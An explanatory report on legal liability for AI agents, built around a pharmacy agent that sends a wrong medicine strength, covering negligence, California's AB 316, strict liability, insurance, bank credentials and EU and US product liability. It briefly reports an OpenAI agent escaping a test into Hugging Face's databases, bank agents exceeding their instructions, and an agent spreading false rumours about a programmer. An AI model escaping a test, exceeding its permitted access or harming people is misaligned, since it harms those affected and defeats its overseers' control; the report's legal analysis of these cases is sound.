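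A firm that expects a lawsuit has to keep its evidence, and US courts can punish one that destroys it. But the patient may not suspect the agent until months later. Public authorities can move faster, and they have leverage that a single patient lacks before suing. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and got into the databases of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI about its records of the agent, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

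The firms can also blame each other. The pharmacy says the software company shipped a bad update, the software company says the pharmacy gave the agent too much access, and both say the underlying model misread the prescription. All of these claims may be true. In some legal systems, the patient can collect the whole sum from any liable firm and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves. California allows this for medical bills and lost wages, but each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A patient there who sues only the pharmacy loses whatever part of those damages the jury assigns to the software company and the model's developer.

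Htin would put more of the burden on developers, on the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A software company can add a warning about doubtful prescriptions once, whereas a thousand pharmacies would each have to pay people to look for them. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that all customers share, but it doesn't apply to a permission that only one pharmacy granted.

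### What California's AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, a firm in California might have argued that the agent acted independently and so broke the chain from the firm's conduct to the harm. That defence would have made version B much worse for injured people.

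The section leaves other defences alone, and mentions evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A Californian pharmacy could not defend itself by saying that the agent picked the strength on its own. It could still argue that:

- something else made the patient ill
- no reasonable pharmacy would have expected the mistake
- the software company, or the doctor who wrote the prescription, was partly at fault
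- it tested, limited and monitored the agent with reasonable care.

The pharmacy cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that the mistake was unforeseeable, and a good lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second. To argue that nobody could have predicted the mistake, however, the pharmacy has to produce evidence about what it knew and what it checked. That helps the patient by moving the argument to human decisions.

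TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, opposed AB 316 because they feared courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence are still allowed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had already noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried it and lost. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

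AB 316 therefore closes a gap that might have opened later more than one that already existed. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Little case law shows how judges will draw the line, and Baker McKenzie notes that few US decisions of any kind explicitly refer to AI agents. California's suit against OpenAI may produce such a decision, though the state is suing under its consumer protection laws and for public nuisance, not for ordinary negligence. But in its complaint the state attacks the same idea as AB 316, describing talk of a "rogue" agent as a story that lets the company disclaim responsibility for preventable harm.

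### When review is worth its cost

Whether the pharmacy was careless to drop review depends on what review would have achieved and what it would have cost. US judges and scholars often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

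Precautions seldom remove the whole risk, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents. The following figures for the pharmacy's agent are invented.

| | All actions | The riskiest actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors among them | 100 | 50 |
| Harm from those errors | 500,000 euros | 400,000 euros |
| Cost of reviewing them | 1,000,000 euros | 100,000 euros |

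Reviewing every action costs twice as much as all the harm, so the formula would not require it even if reviewers never missed an error. But the riskiest actions, such as releasing strong prescription medicines, make up 2% of the actions and cause 80% of the harm. Reviewing one of these costs 5 euros, which buys ten minutes of a clerk's time at 30 euros an hour. Review of this group pays for itself if reviewers prevent more than 25% of the harm from these actions (100,000 out of 400,000 euros).

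A reviewer who catches 70% of errors prevents 280,000 euros of harm for 100,000 euros, so dropping that review would be careless. A reviewer who catches 10% prevents 40,000 euros of harm for the same money, so under the formula the pharmacy does not have to keep that reviewer, and having paid for one does not count in its favour. If a simple program that compares the strength on the label with the prescription would cost 5,000 euros and catch most of the errors, leaving it out is careless whether or not there is a reviewer.

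When reviewers would catch a share of errors between these two rates, the pharmacy can be careless and still not pay. Suppose they would catch 40%. Review would be worth its 100,000 euro cost, because it would prevent 160,000 euros of harm. But each patient normally has to prove that the missing review more likely than not caused their own illness, and a reviewer would have missed 60% of such errors. On those figures alone, every patient loses and the pharmacy keeps the money it saved. A patient may still win with evidence about the particular mistake, for instance that the right strength would have been on the screen next to the wrong one.

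The same problem arises in medicine when a doctor's delay deprives a patient of a 40% chance of recovery, and some US states award damages for the lost chance. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that uncertainty about what an AI system caused closely resembles that in medical malpractice cases, and that courts can extend the existing solutions to AI. Damages for a lost chance would fit the case of the 40% reviewer well. They would not help where courts reject them even in medical cases, as English courts have.

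The formula leaves out several things that matter here:

- Nobody may know the numbers. A new agent has no record of errors. Htin adds that where a firm uses AI because it detects things that people cannot see, such as faint patterns in a scan, the cost of checking it "effectively approaches infinity". He warns that courts may then just infer carelessness from the bad outcome.
- Averages hide clusters. A clerk who misreads one label usually misreads one label. An agent may repeat the same error in every similar order that afternoon.
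- The pharmacy gets the savings and the patients get the injuries. The formula adds the two together as if they belonged to the same person.
- Somebody has to put a price on illness and death.
- Legislation can override the whole calculation. If the law requires a pharmacist to check every prescription, it doesn't matter that checking costs more than it saves.

Some harm remains even when everyone takes all the care the formula requires. With the 70% reviewer in place, errors in the riskiest actions still cause 120,000 euros of harm, and errors in the rest cause 100,000 euros. If no other precaution was worth its cost, nobody was negligent, and the injured people bear those 220,000 euros themselves.

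### Liability without proof of fault

Strict liability would make the pharmacy or the software company pay those 220,000 euros. The patient would still have to prove that the agent caused the illness, but not that anyone had made a careless decision. Strict liability need not lead to less care, because a pharmacy that pays for all the harm still saves money by hiring the 70% reviewer. The pharmacy also has a reason to consider whether the agent should handle strong medicines at all, a question that seldom comes up in a negligence claim.

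David Vladeck proposed something like this for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), so that people hurt in accidents nobody can explain would not have to prove a fault. Renee Henson (2024) and Gabriel Weil (2024) each suggested applying the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. That rule might cover the development of very capable models. It probably does not cover the pharmacy, because it generally applies only to uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when done with care.

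In October 2020, the European Parliament passed a resolution recommending strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a cap of 2 million euros for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed a milder directive in 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

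A 2026 proposal from Harvard starts from the law of animals, which also cause harm without being people whom anyone can sue. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock describes a framework that he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning whether a responsible party controls them:

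| | Has an owner | Has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot | Fox, such as an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull, such as a military AI system | Wolf, such as an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives a hospital system that ranks emergency patients as another example of a pit bull, so the pharmacy's agent is probably one too. The owner of a pit bull is responsible for what it does and faces closer regulation, while with a wolf there is nobody to sue. Weinstock expects wolves to appear when thousands of agents delegate to one another until no one can trace an act back to a person. He puts agents that people start and then forget in a separate class, which he compares to stray dogs.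 His remedies include the equivalent of a dog collar that identifies an agent's owner, so that a bank's website could turn away any agent without one. He also thinks lawmakers should consider in advance whether to give some agents a legal status like a corporation's, so that people could sue them.

Weinstock doesn't call this strict liability, but the common law on animals has two strict liability rules. Someone who keeps a wild animal generally pays for the physical harm it does, however carefully they kept it. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous, although many US states have stricter statutes for dog bites. Applied to agents, the rule for wild animals would solve the patient's problem of proof. The rule for domestic animals would solve less of it, because the patient would have to show that the pharmacy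 knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was unusually dangerous, so the first patient to fall ill might get nothing.

Htin argues that strict liability burdens innovation by making developers pay for remote risks, could stifle open-source development, and suits products that stay the same after sale. AI systems change, and he thinks a continuing duty to monitor them works better than a single test for defects. The open-source objection is serious for a developer who gives a model away and cannot see what others do with it. It is much weaker for the pharmacy, which chose the agent, earns money from it and can switch it off.

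Applying strict liability only to agents could also keep a worse system in use. Suppose human clerks would make 200 errors, 150 of them careless, while an agent would make 160, and each error would cause equal harm. The pharmacy would pay only for the 150 careless errors if it kept the clerks, but for all 160 if it used the agent. It might therefore keep the clerks, even though more patients would fall ill. A legislature could avoid this by making pharmacies strictly liable for every wrong medicine, whether a person or an agent sent it.

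Herbosch thinks AI mostly behaves like earlier products and needs targeted changes to tort law, not a new regime. Claims against manufacturers for defective products already often don't require proof of fault. Htin proposes a compromise in which courts would presume negligence when nobody can explain a harm, unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. That would spare the patient much of the search for documents. But the developer could prove this with paperwork, and if the paperwork does little to reduce errors, the standard would itself become a liability shield.

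### Contracts, insurance and firms that cannot pay

If the patient wins against the pharmacy, the pharmacy will want the software company to share the loss, and their contract usually determines whether it must. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the past year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the pharmacy pays 12,000 euros a year for the agent and owes the patient 300,000, it may get back 12,000. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, can override such a cap. But AI suppliers' indemnities typically cover copyright claims, not an agent's mistakes, and some contracts make the customer indemnify the supplier for the customer's use of the product.

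These terms bind only the pharmacy, because the patient never signed them. The patient can still sue the software company directly, but would again face the difficulty of proving that it was careless. The cap mainly leaves the cost with the deployer, which often knows least about how the agent works. Because the deployer pays for most of the mistakes, it has a good reason to keep a reviewer.

Insurance may not cover negligence claims over an AI agent's actions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if the claim arises out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only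 for defamation and similar harms.

US courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so the clerk's approval of the parcel in version A would probably not restore the cover, because the wrong strength still came from the agent. A pharmacy normally has separate professional insurance for dispensing errors, which these forms do not affect. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to practically any use of AI.

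Other insurers do cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Htin expects insurers to enforce something like the Hand formula, because a firm will adopt a precaution if it costs less than the premium it saves. An insurer that gave a discount for every "human in the loop" would lower premiums even for firms whose reviewers catch nothing. Because it also pays the claims, it has more reason than most to check what reviewers catch.

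Finally, the liable company may not have enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up with 50,000 euros in assets runs an agent that could do 5 million euros of harm. Its owners generally do not have to pay the company's debts, so the most the company can lose is 50,000 euros. A review that costs 100,000 euros makes no financial sense for the company, even if it would definitely prevent the harm. Neither negligence nor strict liability changes this. Compulsory insurance would change it, as it does for cars, if insurers are willing to sell it.

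### Customers who give an agent their bank password

Banks have begun to warn that customers who give AI agents access to their accounts will bear some of the losses. On JPMorgan Chase's earnings call of 13 October 2026, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Executives added that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details did something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Bank of America told customers who share their credentials that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access," according to an email quoted in Keverenge's *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026).

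The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, often to 50 dollars if they promptly report a stolen card or password. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. It is unclear how this exception applies when a customer tells an agent to pay the electricity bill and it buys a holiday instead. The bank will say that the customer handed over the password. The customer can answer that the exception covers only a "person" and software is not one, although the company that runs the agent is.

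The pharmacy would have less protection, because the Act covers only consumers. For business accounts, US law generally lets the bank charge the customer for a payment that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security check. An agent using the pharmacy's credentials would normally pass that check.

Axios reported on 22 October that large US banks had found outside AI agents in customers' accounts and that some seemed to have exceeded their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *You don't want rogue agents*, that the bank prefers customer-authorised data sharing through approved intermediaries. Hong also reports that the German bank Scalable Capital has let AI assistants place trades since August 2026 but requires users to approve them.

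That approval can stop a bad trade. It also puts the customer in the clerk's position, because someone who has clicked "approve" can hardly claim afterwards that the trade was unauthorised. Whether the customer understood the trade may not affect who pays.

### The clinic's 40,000 euros

The clinic lost 40,000 euros of income when the agent wrongly cancelled its order. Even if the clinic proves that the pharmacy was careless, its negligence claim may fail. Most common-law courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on the metal it could have melted during the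 outage.

Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise create endless claims. If an order is cancelled, the clinic might lose income, its cleaners might lose shifts and the café next door might lose customers. California allows some exceptions where the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, but the software company has probably never heard of this clinic, so an exception is unlikely to apply.

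So the clinic has to rely on its contract with the pharmacy. If the pharmacy's terms validly limit its liability to the value of the order, which was 2,000 euros, the clinic recovers only that amount. The clinic has no contract with the software company, and the pharmacy has little reason to pursue that company for a loss the pharmacy does not have to pay.

Insurance is unlikely to cover the shortfall. The pharmacy's general liability policy covers injuries and damaged property, so it would not have paid for the clinic's lost income even without the AI exclusions. Professional liability cover might pay, but only up to what the pharmacy legally owes. The clinic's own business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, such as a fire. AB 316 does not help, because the pharmacy blaming the agent was not what kept the clinic from recovering its loss. Strict liability modelled on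 animal law would not help either, because it is limited to physical harm. The clinic is left with a loss of 38,000 euros, as it would be if a clerk had approved the cancellation.

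## Product liability for AI agents

In version B of the pharmacy example, the patient who took the wrong strength has trouble finding a careless human decision. In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect made them ill, but not that anybody was careless. The claim is against the manufacturer, which here is normally the software company that supplied the agent, not the pharmacy.

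*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the European Union's new product liability law. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, so lawyers argued about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles the question by including software in the definition of a product.

### When and where the new rules apply

A directive binds member states rather than companies, so each state has to turn this one into national law (transpose it) by 9 December 2026. Under Article 2, the new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, because the old one covers only products from before 9 December. The EU corrected this in May 2026, with wording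 from the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025).

It is unclear whether the old or the new rules govern an agent that the software company first supplied in October 2026 and has updated every week since. The old rules probably apply at first. But under Article 17, the ten-year time limit for claims restarts when somebody substantially modifies a product. This suggests that a big enough update creates a new product, and courts will have to decide how big the update must be.

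The table combines a count from late summer 2026 in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) with later news about Germany and Austria from Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The status of some other states may have changed since the summer.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
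| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, which Nicolas (2026) describes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, so its law will almost certainly be late.

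A patient in a member state that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law cannot enforce the directive against the software company. National judges must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. This might let them treat software as a product, but probably wouldn't let them apply the directive's new rules that make it easier for the patient to prove a claim. The patient might also be able to sue the state for the delay under the EU Court of Justice's 1991 *Francovich* ruling.

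### Who counts as the manufacturer

The patient first has to identify the defective product, which is the agent. The tablets were sound but wrong for this patient. It makes no difference that the agent runs in the cloud. Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, excludes mere information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU Court of Justice had held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A claim over a chatbot that only gives bad advice may face a similar problem, but the case is much easier when an agent releases the parcel itself.

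Under Article 4, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one developed, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes a firm that sells an agent under its own brand.

A firm that merely uses somebody else's agent is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who prepares letters to clients with ChatGPT. She is liable for mistakes in the letters, but under the ordinary rules. The pharmacy could become a manufacturer in any of these ways:

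- It builds the agent for its own use.
- It puts its own name on the agent. If the website introduces "Anna, our pharmacy assistant", the patient can argue that the pharmacy presents itself as Anna's manufacturer. The pharmacy will say that it was naming a service.
- It substantially modifies the agent outside the software company's control and then puts it to use (Article 8). Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must alter the agent's original performance, purpose or type in a way the software company's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create or increase a danger.

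The last rule could matter when a deployer drops per-action approval. If the software company offers a setting that turns approval off, the company has foreseen the change, so the pharmacy probably does not become a manufacturer by using the setting. If the pharmacy instead writes a script that clicks "approve" every time, the patient has a much better argument that the pharmacy has become a manufacturer.

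The company that made the underlying model is also liable if the model caused the defect. Developers who release an open-source model outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a software company that builds a commercial agent on that model is not.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This works well for physical goods such as toasters, because somebody has to import them. But if the pharmacy subscribes directly to an American company's online agent, there may be no importer, and there is a representative only if the company has appointed one. Without either, the patient might have to collect any compensation in the United States.

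### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

The directive gives no error rate above which an agent is defective. Suppose an agent sends the wrong strength once in 100,000 parcels, while human pharmacists do so once in 20,000. The software company will argue that the agent is safer than the pharmacists it replaced, while the patient will argue that simply comparing the label with the prescription would have stopped this parcel. The patient seems to have the better argument. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that patients can expect particularly high safety from pacemakers, and the same arguably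 applies to software that releases prescription medicine. If no available check would have caught the mistake, the outcome is much harder to predict.

The agent may also have changed since the pharmacy bought it. Suppose it keeps notes on past orders. After clerks approved 200 parcels of the higher strength for one doctor's patients without looking closely, it began treating that strength as the doctor's default. Under Article 7, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning.

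A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates counts as having control. The software company is therefore probably liable for what the agent learned from the clerks, even though it never saw those orders.

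### What damage counts

Only natural persons, meaning humans and not companies, can claim, and only for the kinds of damage in Article 6.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The patient's illness, and wages lost because of it | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes |
| A damaged laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes |
| Deleted files that their owner uses for work and at home | Apparently not |
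| A company's customer database | No |
| The refund of 400 euros | No |
| The clinic's lost income of 40,000 euros | No |
| Money that an agent moves out of a bank account | No |

Article 6 treats the laptop and the files differently because it excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but excludes data if anyone uses them professionally. The patient's lost wages count because they result from covered damage, but financial loss by itself does not.

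These limits exclude much of the harm office agents can cause. An agent that answers email, pays invoices and edits databases will seldom injure anyone, but it can easily lose a business a lot of money. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's warning that customers who give an agent their login details may bear the losses. The directive would not help those customers, even if the agent was plainly defective.

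### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but gets help proving the defect and the causal link. Under Article 9, a court can order the software company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The prescription, the box and a doctor's report should be enough for that. The order must be proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from the patient, such as medical records.

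Reed Smith warns companies that they may have to compile their evidence in a form a court can easily understand, not just hand over files. It adds that in many member states companies cannot withhold communications with their in-house lawyers as privileged. Such disclosure is a big change for countries where courts traditionally ordered little of it.

But under Article 9, the patient can only get evidence from the defendant. If the pharmacy holds the logs and is not a manufacturer, the patient needs some other national rule to get them, or has to sue the pharmacy as well. Disclosure is also limited to records that exist, so an order may pose little risk to a company that keeps few logs.

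Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the patient cannot prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the agent breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm (possibly including duties under the EU AI Act), or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
- If the agent is defective and the illness is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
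- If the patient still faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, causation or both once the patient shows that they are likely.

The software company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

If the prescription clearly called for 5 milligrams and the agent sent 50, that looks like an obvious malfunction, and overdose symptoms are typical of it. The patient could then win without explaining why the agent chose 50. If the scan was smudged, the company can argue that misreading a smudge is not a malfunction, and the patient would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties. Under Recital 48, the patient can show that the difficulties are excessive without explaining how the AI system works or why it makes causation hard to prove.

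This rule helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be close to certain of a fact, so having to show only that it is "likely" makes a claim easier to prove. In Ireland, claimants already only have to show that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith notes that Finland's and Sweden's drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

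### The remaining defences

The most important defence left to the software company is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the company controlled the agent. The company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. As with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how broadly a court describes the defect. Anyone who builds on a language model knows that it sometimes gets numbers wrong, so the defence would be unlikely to succeed if the court described the defect that broadly. Finland does not allow the defence, while Germany allows it except for genetic engineering products.

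The software company's liability can be reduced if the patient was also at fault, for example by noticing the wrong strength on the box and taking the tablets anyway. The company's contract with the pharmacy cannot limit what the patient recovers (Article 15), so the contract's liability cap of one year's fees does not apply to the patient's claim.

The patient has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a public or industry scheme.

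### What the deployer's reviewer is worth to the manufacturer

In version A, the software company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the clerk. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that also helped to cause the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If the patient's claim is worth 300,000 euros, the software company owes the full amount.

The clerk's role can still affect whether the agent is defective. The software company might argue that it sold a tool for proposing orders for a pharmacist to check, so nobody was entitled to expect the tool to be safe alone. This would be a good argument if pharmacists did check. But Article 7 refers to reasonably foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that clerks with a long queue will approve orders without reading them. The company has a stronger case if the agent displayed a red warning that the strengths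 did not match and the clerk overrode it, because the agent may then not have been defective.

Article 13 has a different rule for the injured person's own fault, which can reduce or eliminate the manufacturer's liability. Suppose the patient uses a personal agent that orders medicines and asks the patient to approve each order. If the patient carelessly approves the wrong strength, the agent's manufacturer can cite that approval as the patient's fault. An approval step therefore protects the manufacturer much more when the potential victim gives the approval than when a pharmacy clerk does.

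After the patient has been paid, the two firms can argue about who bears the loss under national law and their contract. The clerk's carelessness counts at this stage. If a court puts 40% of the responsibility on the pharmacy, the software company can recover 120,000 of the 300,000 euros it paid. If the pharmacy is bankrupt, the software company, not the patient, bears that loss. In version B, the software company would instead argue that the pharmacy was careless to turn approval off.

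Article 15 protects only the injured person, so the firms can agree to split losses between themselves in almost any way. A supplier could require that a pharmacist "verify" every prescription medicine, and make the pharmacy cover all losses if that does not happen. If the pharmacy instead had a clerk spend 20 seconds on each parcel, it would breach the contract every day, probably without anyone noticing until a patient fell ill. The supplier would still have to pay the patient first, but it could then recover the full amount from the pharmacy, so it could gain a lot from requiring review even if the review caught very little.

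The directive does limit one kind of claim between firms. Under Article 12, the software company cannot pursue a small enterprise for defects in a component it supplied, such as a program that reads prescriptions, if the company agreed not to.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible property. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

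In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother whose son was allegedly murdered by a man released before trial sued over the risk score that New Jersey courts used when making release decisions. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the makers of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

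Conway's distinction favours people injured by an agent. The patient objects that the software released a parcel without a check, which is a complaint about design. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. It would also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer, much as the EU directive does.

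### A missing approval step as a design defect

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states use this test or something close to it. The patient could propose an agent that waits for a person's approval before releasing prescription medicine. That design is clearly feasible, since version A has it.

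The patient would find it harder to show that approval would have helped. If reviewers with 20 seconds catch 10% of wrong strengths, adding one would probably not have prevented the injury. The software company would want to prove this, but doing so would undermine any advertising that presents human approval as a safety feature. The patient might do better to propose a program that compares the strengths and sends only the mismatches to a pharmacist. California's rule is more generous to the patient. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

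Many agents come with an approval setting that the customer can switch on. The closest precedents for this concern machinery, and they point in different directions:

- In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), an 18-year-old injured his hand in a punch press that had no safety device. The manufacturer said that buyers customarily installed their own. New Jersey's highest court held that this expectation was no excuse if the manufacturer could feasibly have installed the device itself.
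- In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver. Her employer had bought the bus without the optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court sided with the manufacturer. The employer knew buses well and knew about the alarm, the bus was reasonably safe without one in some normal uses, and the employer was able to weigh the risks of its own use.

A pharmacy chain that has its own engineers, tested the agent and then chose to run it without human approval looks like the employer in *Scarangella*, but a small pharmacy that never opened the settings page does not. The comparison is imperfect even for the chain, because the chain would be weighing its own savings against injuries to patients, who had no say in the decision.

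A line in the manual such as "always have a pharmacist check" probably would not protect the software company from liability. Under the Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted.

The clerk's approval can protect the software company more in the United States than in the EU. In many states, the jury divides responsibility among everyone at fault, and a defendant may then owe only its own share. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. The clinic is no better off under US law, which also generally excludes purely financial loss from product liability.

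### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help with claims that require proof of fault. These include claims against a deployer like the pharmacy, which normally isn't liable under the product rules. The directive would have covered any damage that national law compensates. In a country like France, where people can recover purely financial loss through negligence claims, that could have included the clinic's 40,000 euros. But the clinic would still have had to show that somebody was careless.

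The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, objected to calls for more regulation, replying that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet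 in force.

The 2024 directive already treats a defective agent that injures someone much like a defective charger, so Van Sparrentak's charger comparison is not a very good example. Her point about testing is better. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test, the victim was Hugging Face, which cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. A human victim's claim might also have failed, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Whether an internal test counts as putting a product into service is debatable.

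The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss alongside van Sparrentak and the Socialist Brando Benifei among those who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

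There is also a reasonable case for waiting, since no court has yet applied the new product rules to an agent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, made a different argument in Dublin in October, repeatedly saying that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Regulators can fine companies under the Act, but neither the patient nor the clinic would receive any of that money.

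## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Whether the AI Act is enough for autonomous agents, as Virkkunen claims, depends on which agents it covers and what it requires of the firms that build and use them. Its main rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in areas where the Act imposes its most extensive duties, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 covers what the provider of such a system must build, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do when using it.

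The pharmacy's existing agent is probably not high-risk, so suppose the pharmacy also gets a recruitment agent. The pharmacy wants to hire 20 clerks and receives 3,000 applications. The agent reads them, ranks the applicants and emails the rejections. In version A, a recruiter spends 20 seconds on each rejection before approving it. In version B, the agent sends the rejections without approval.

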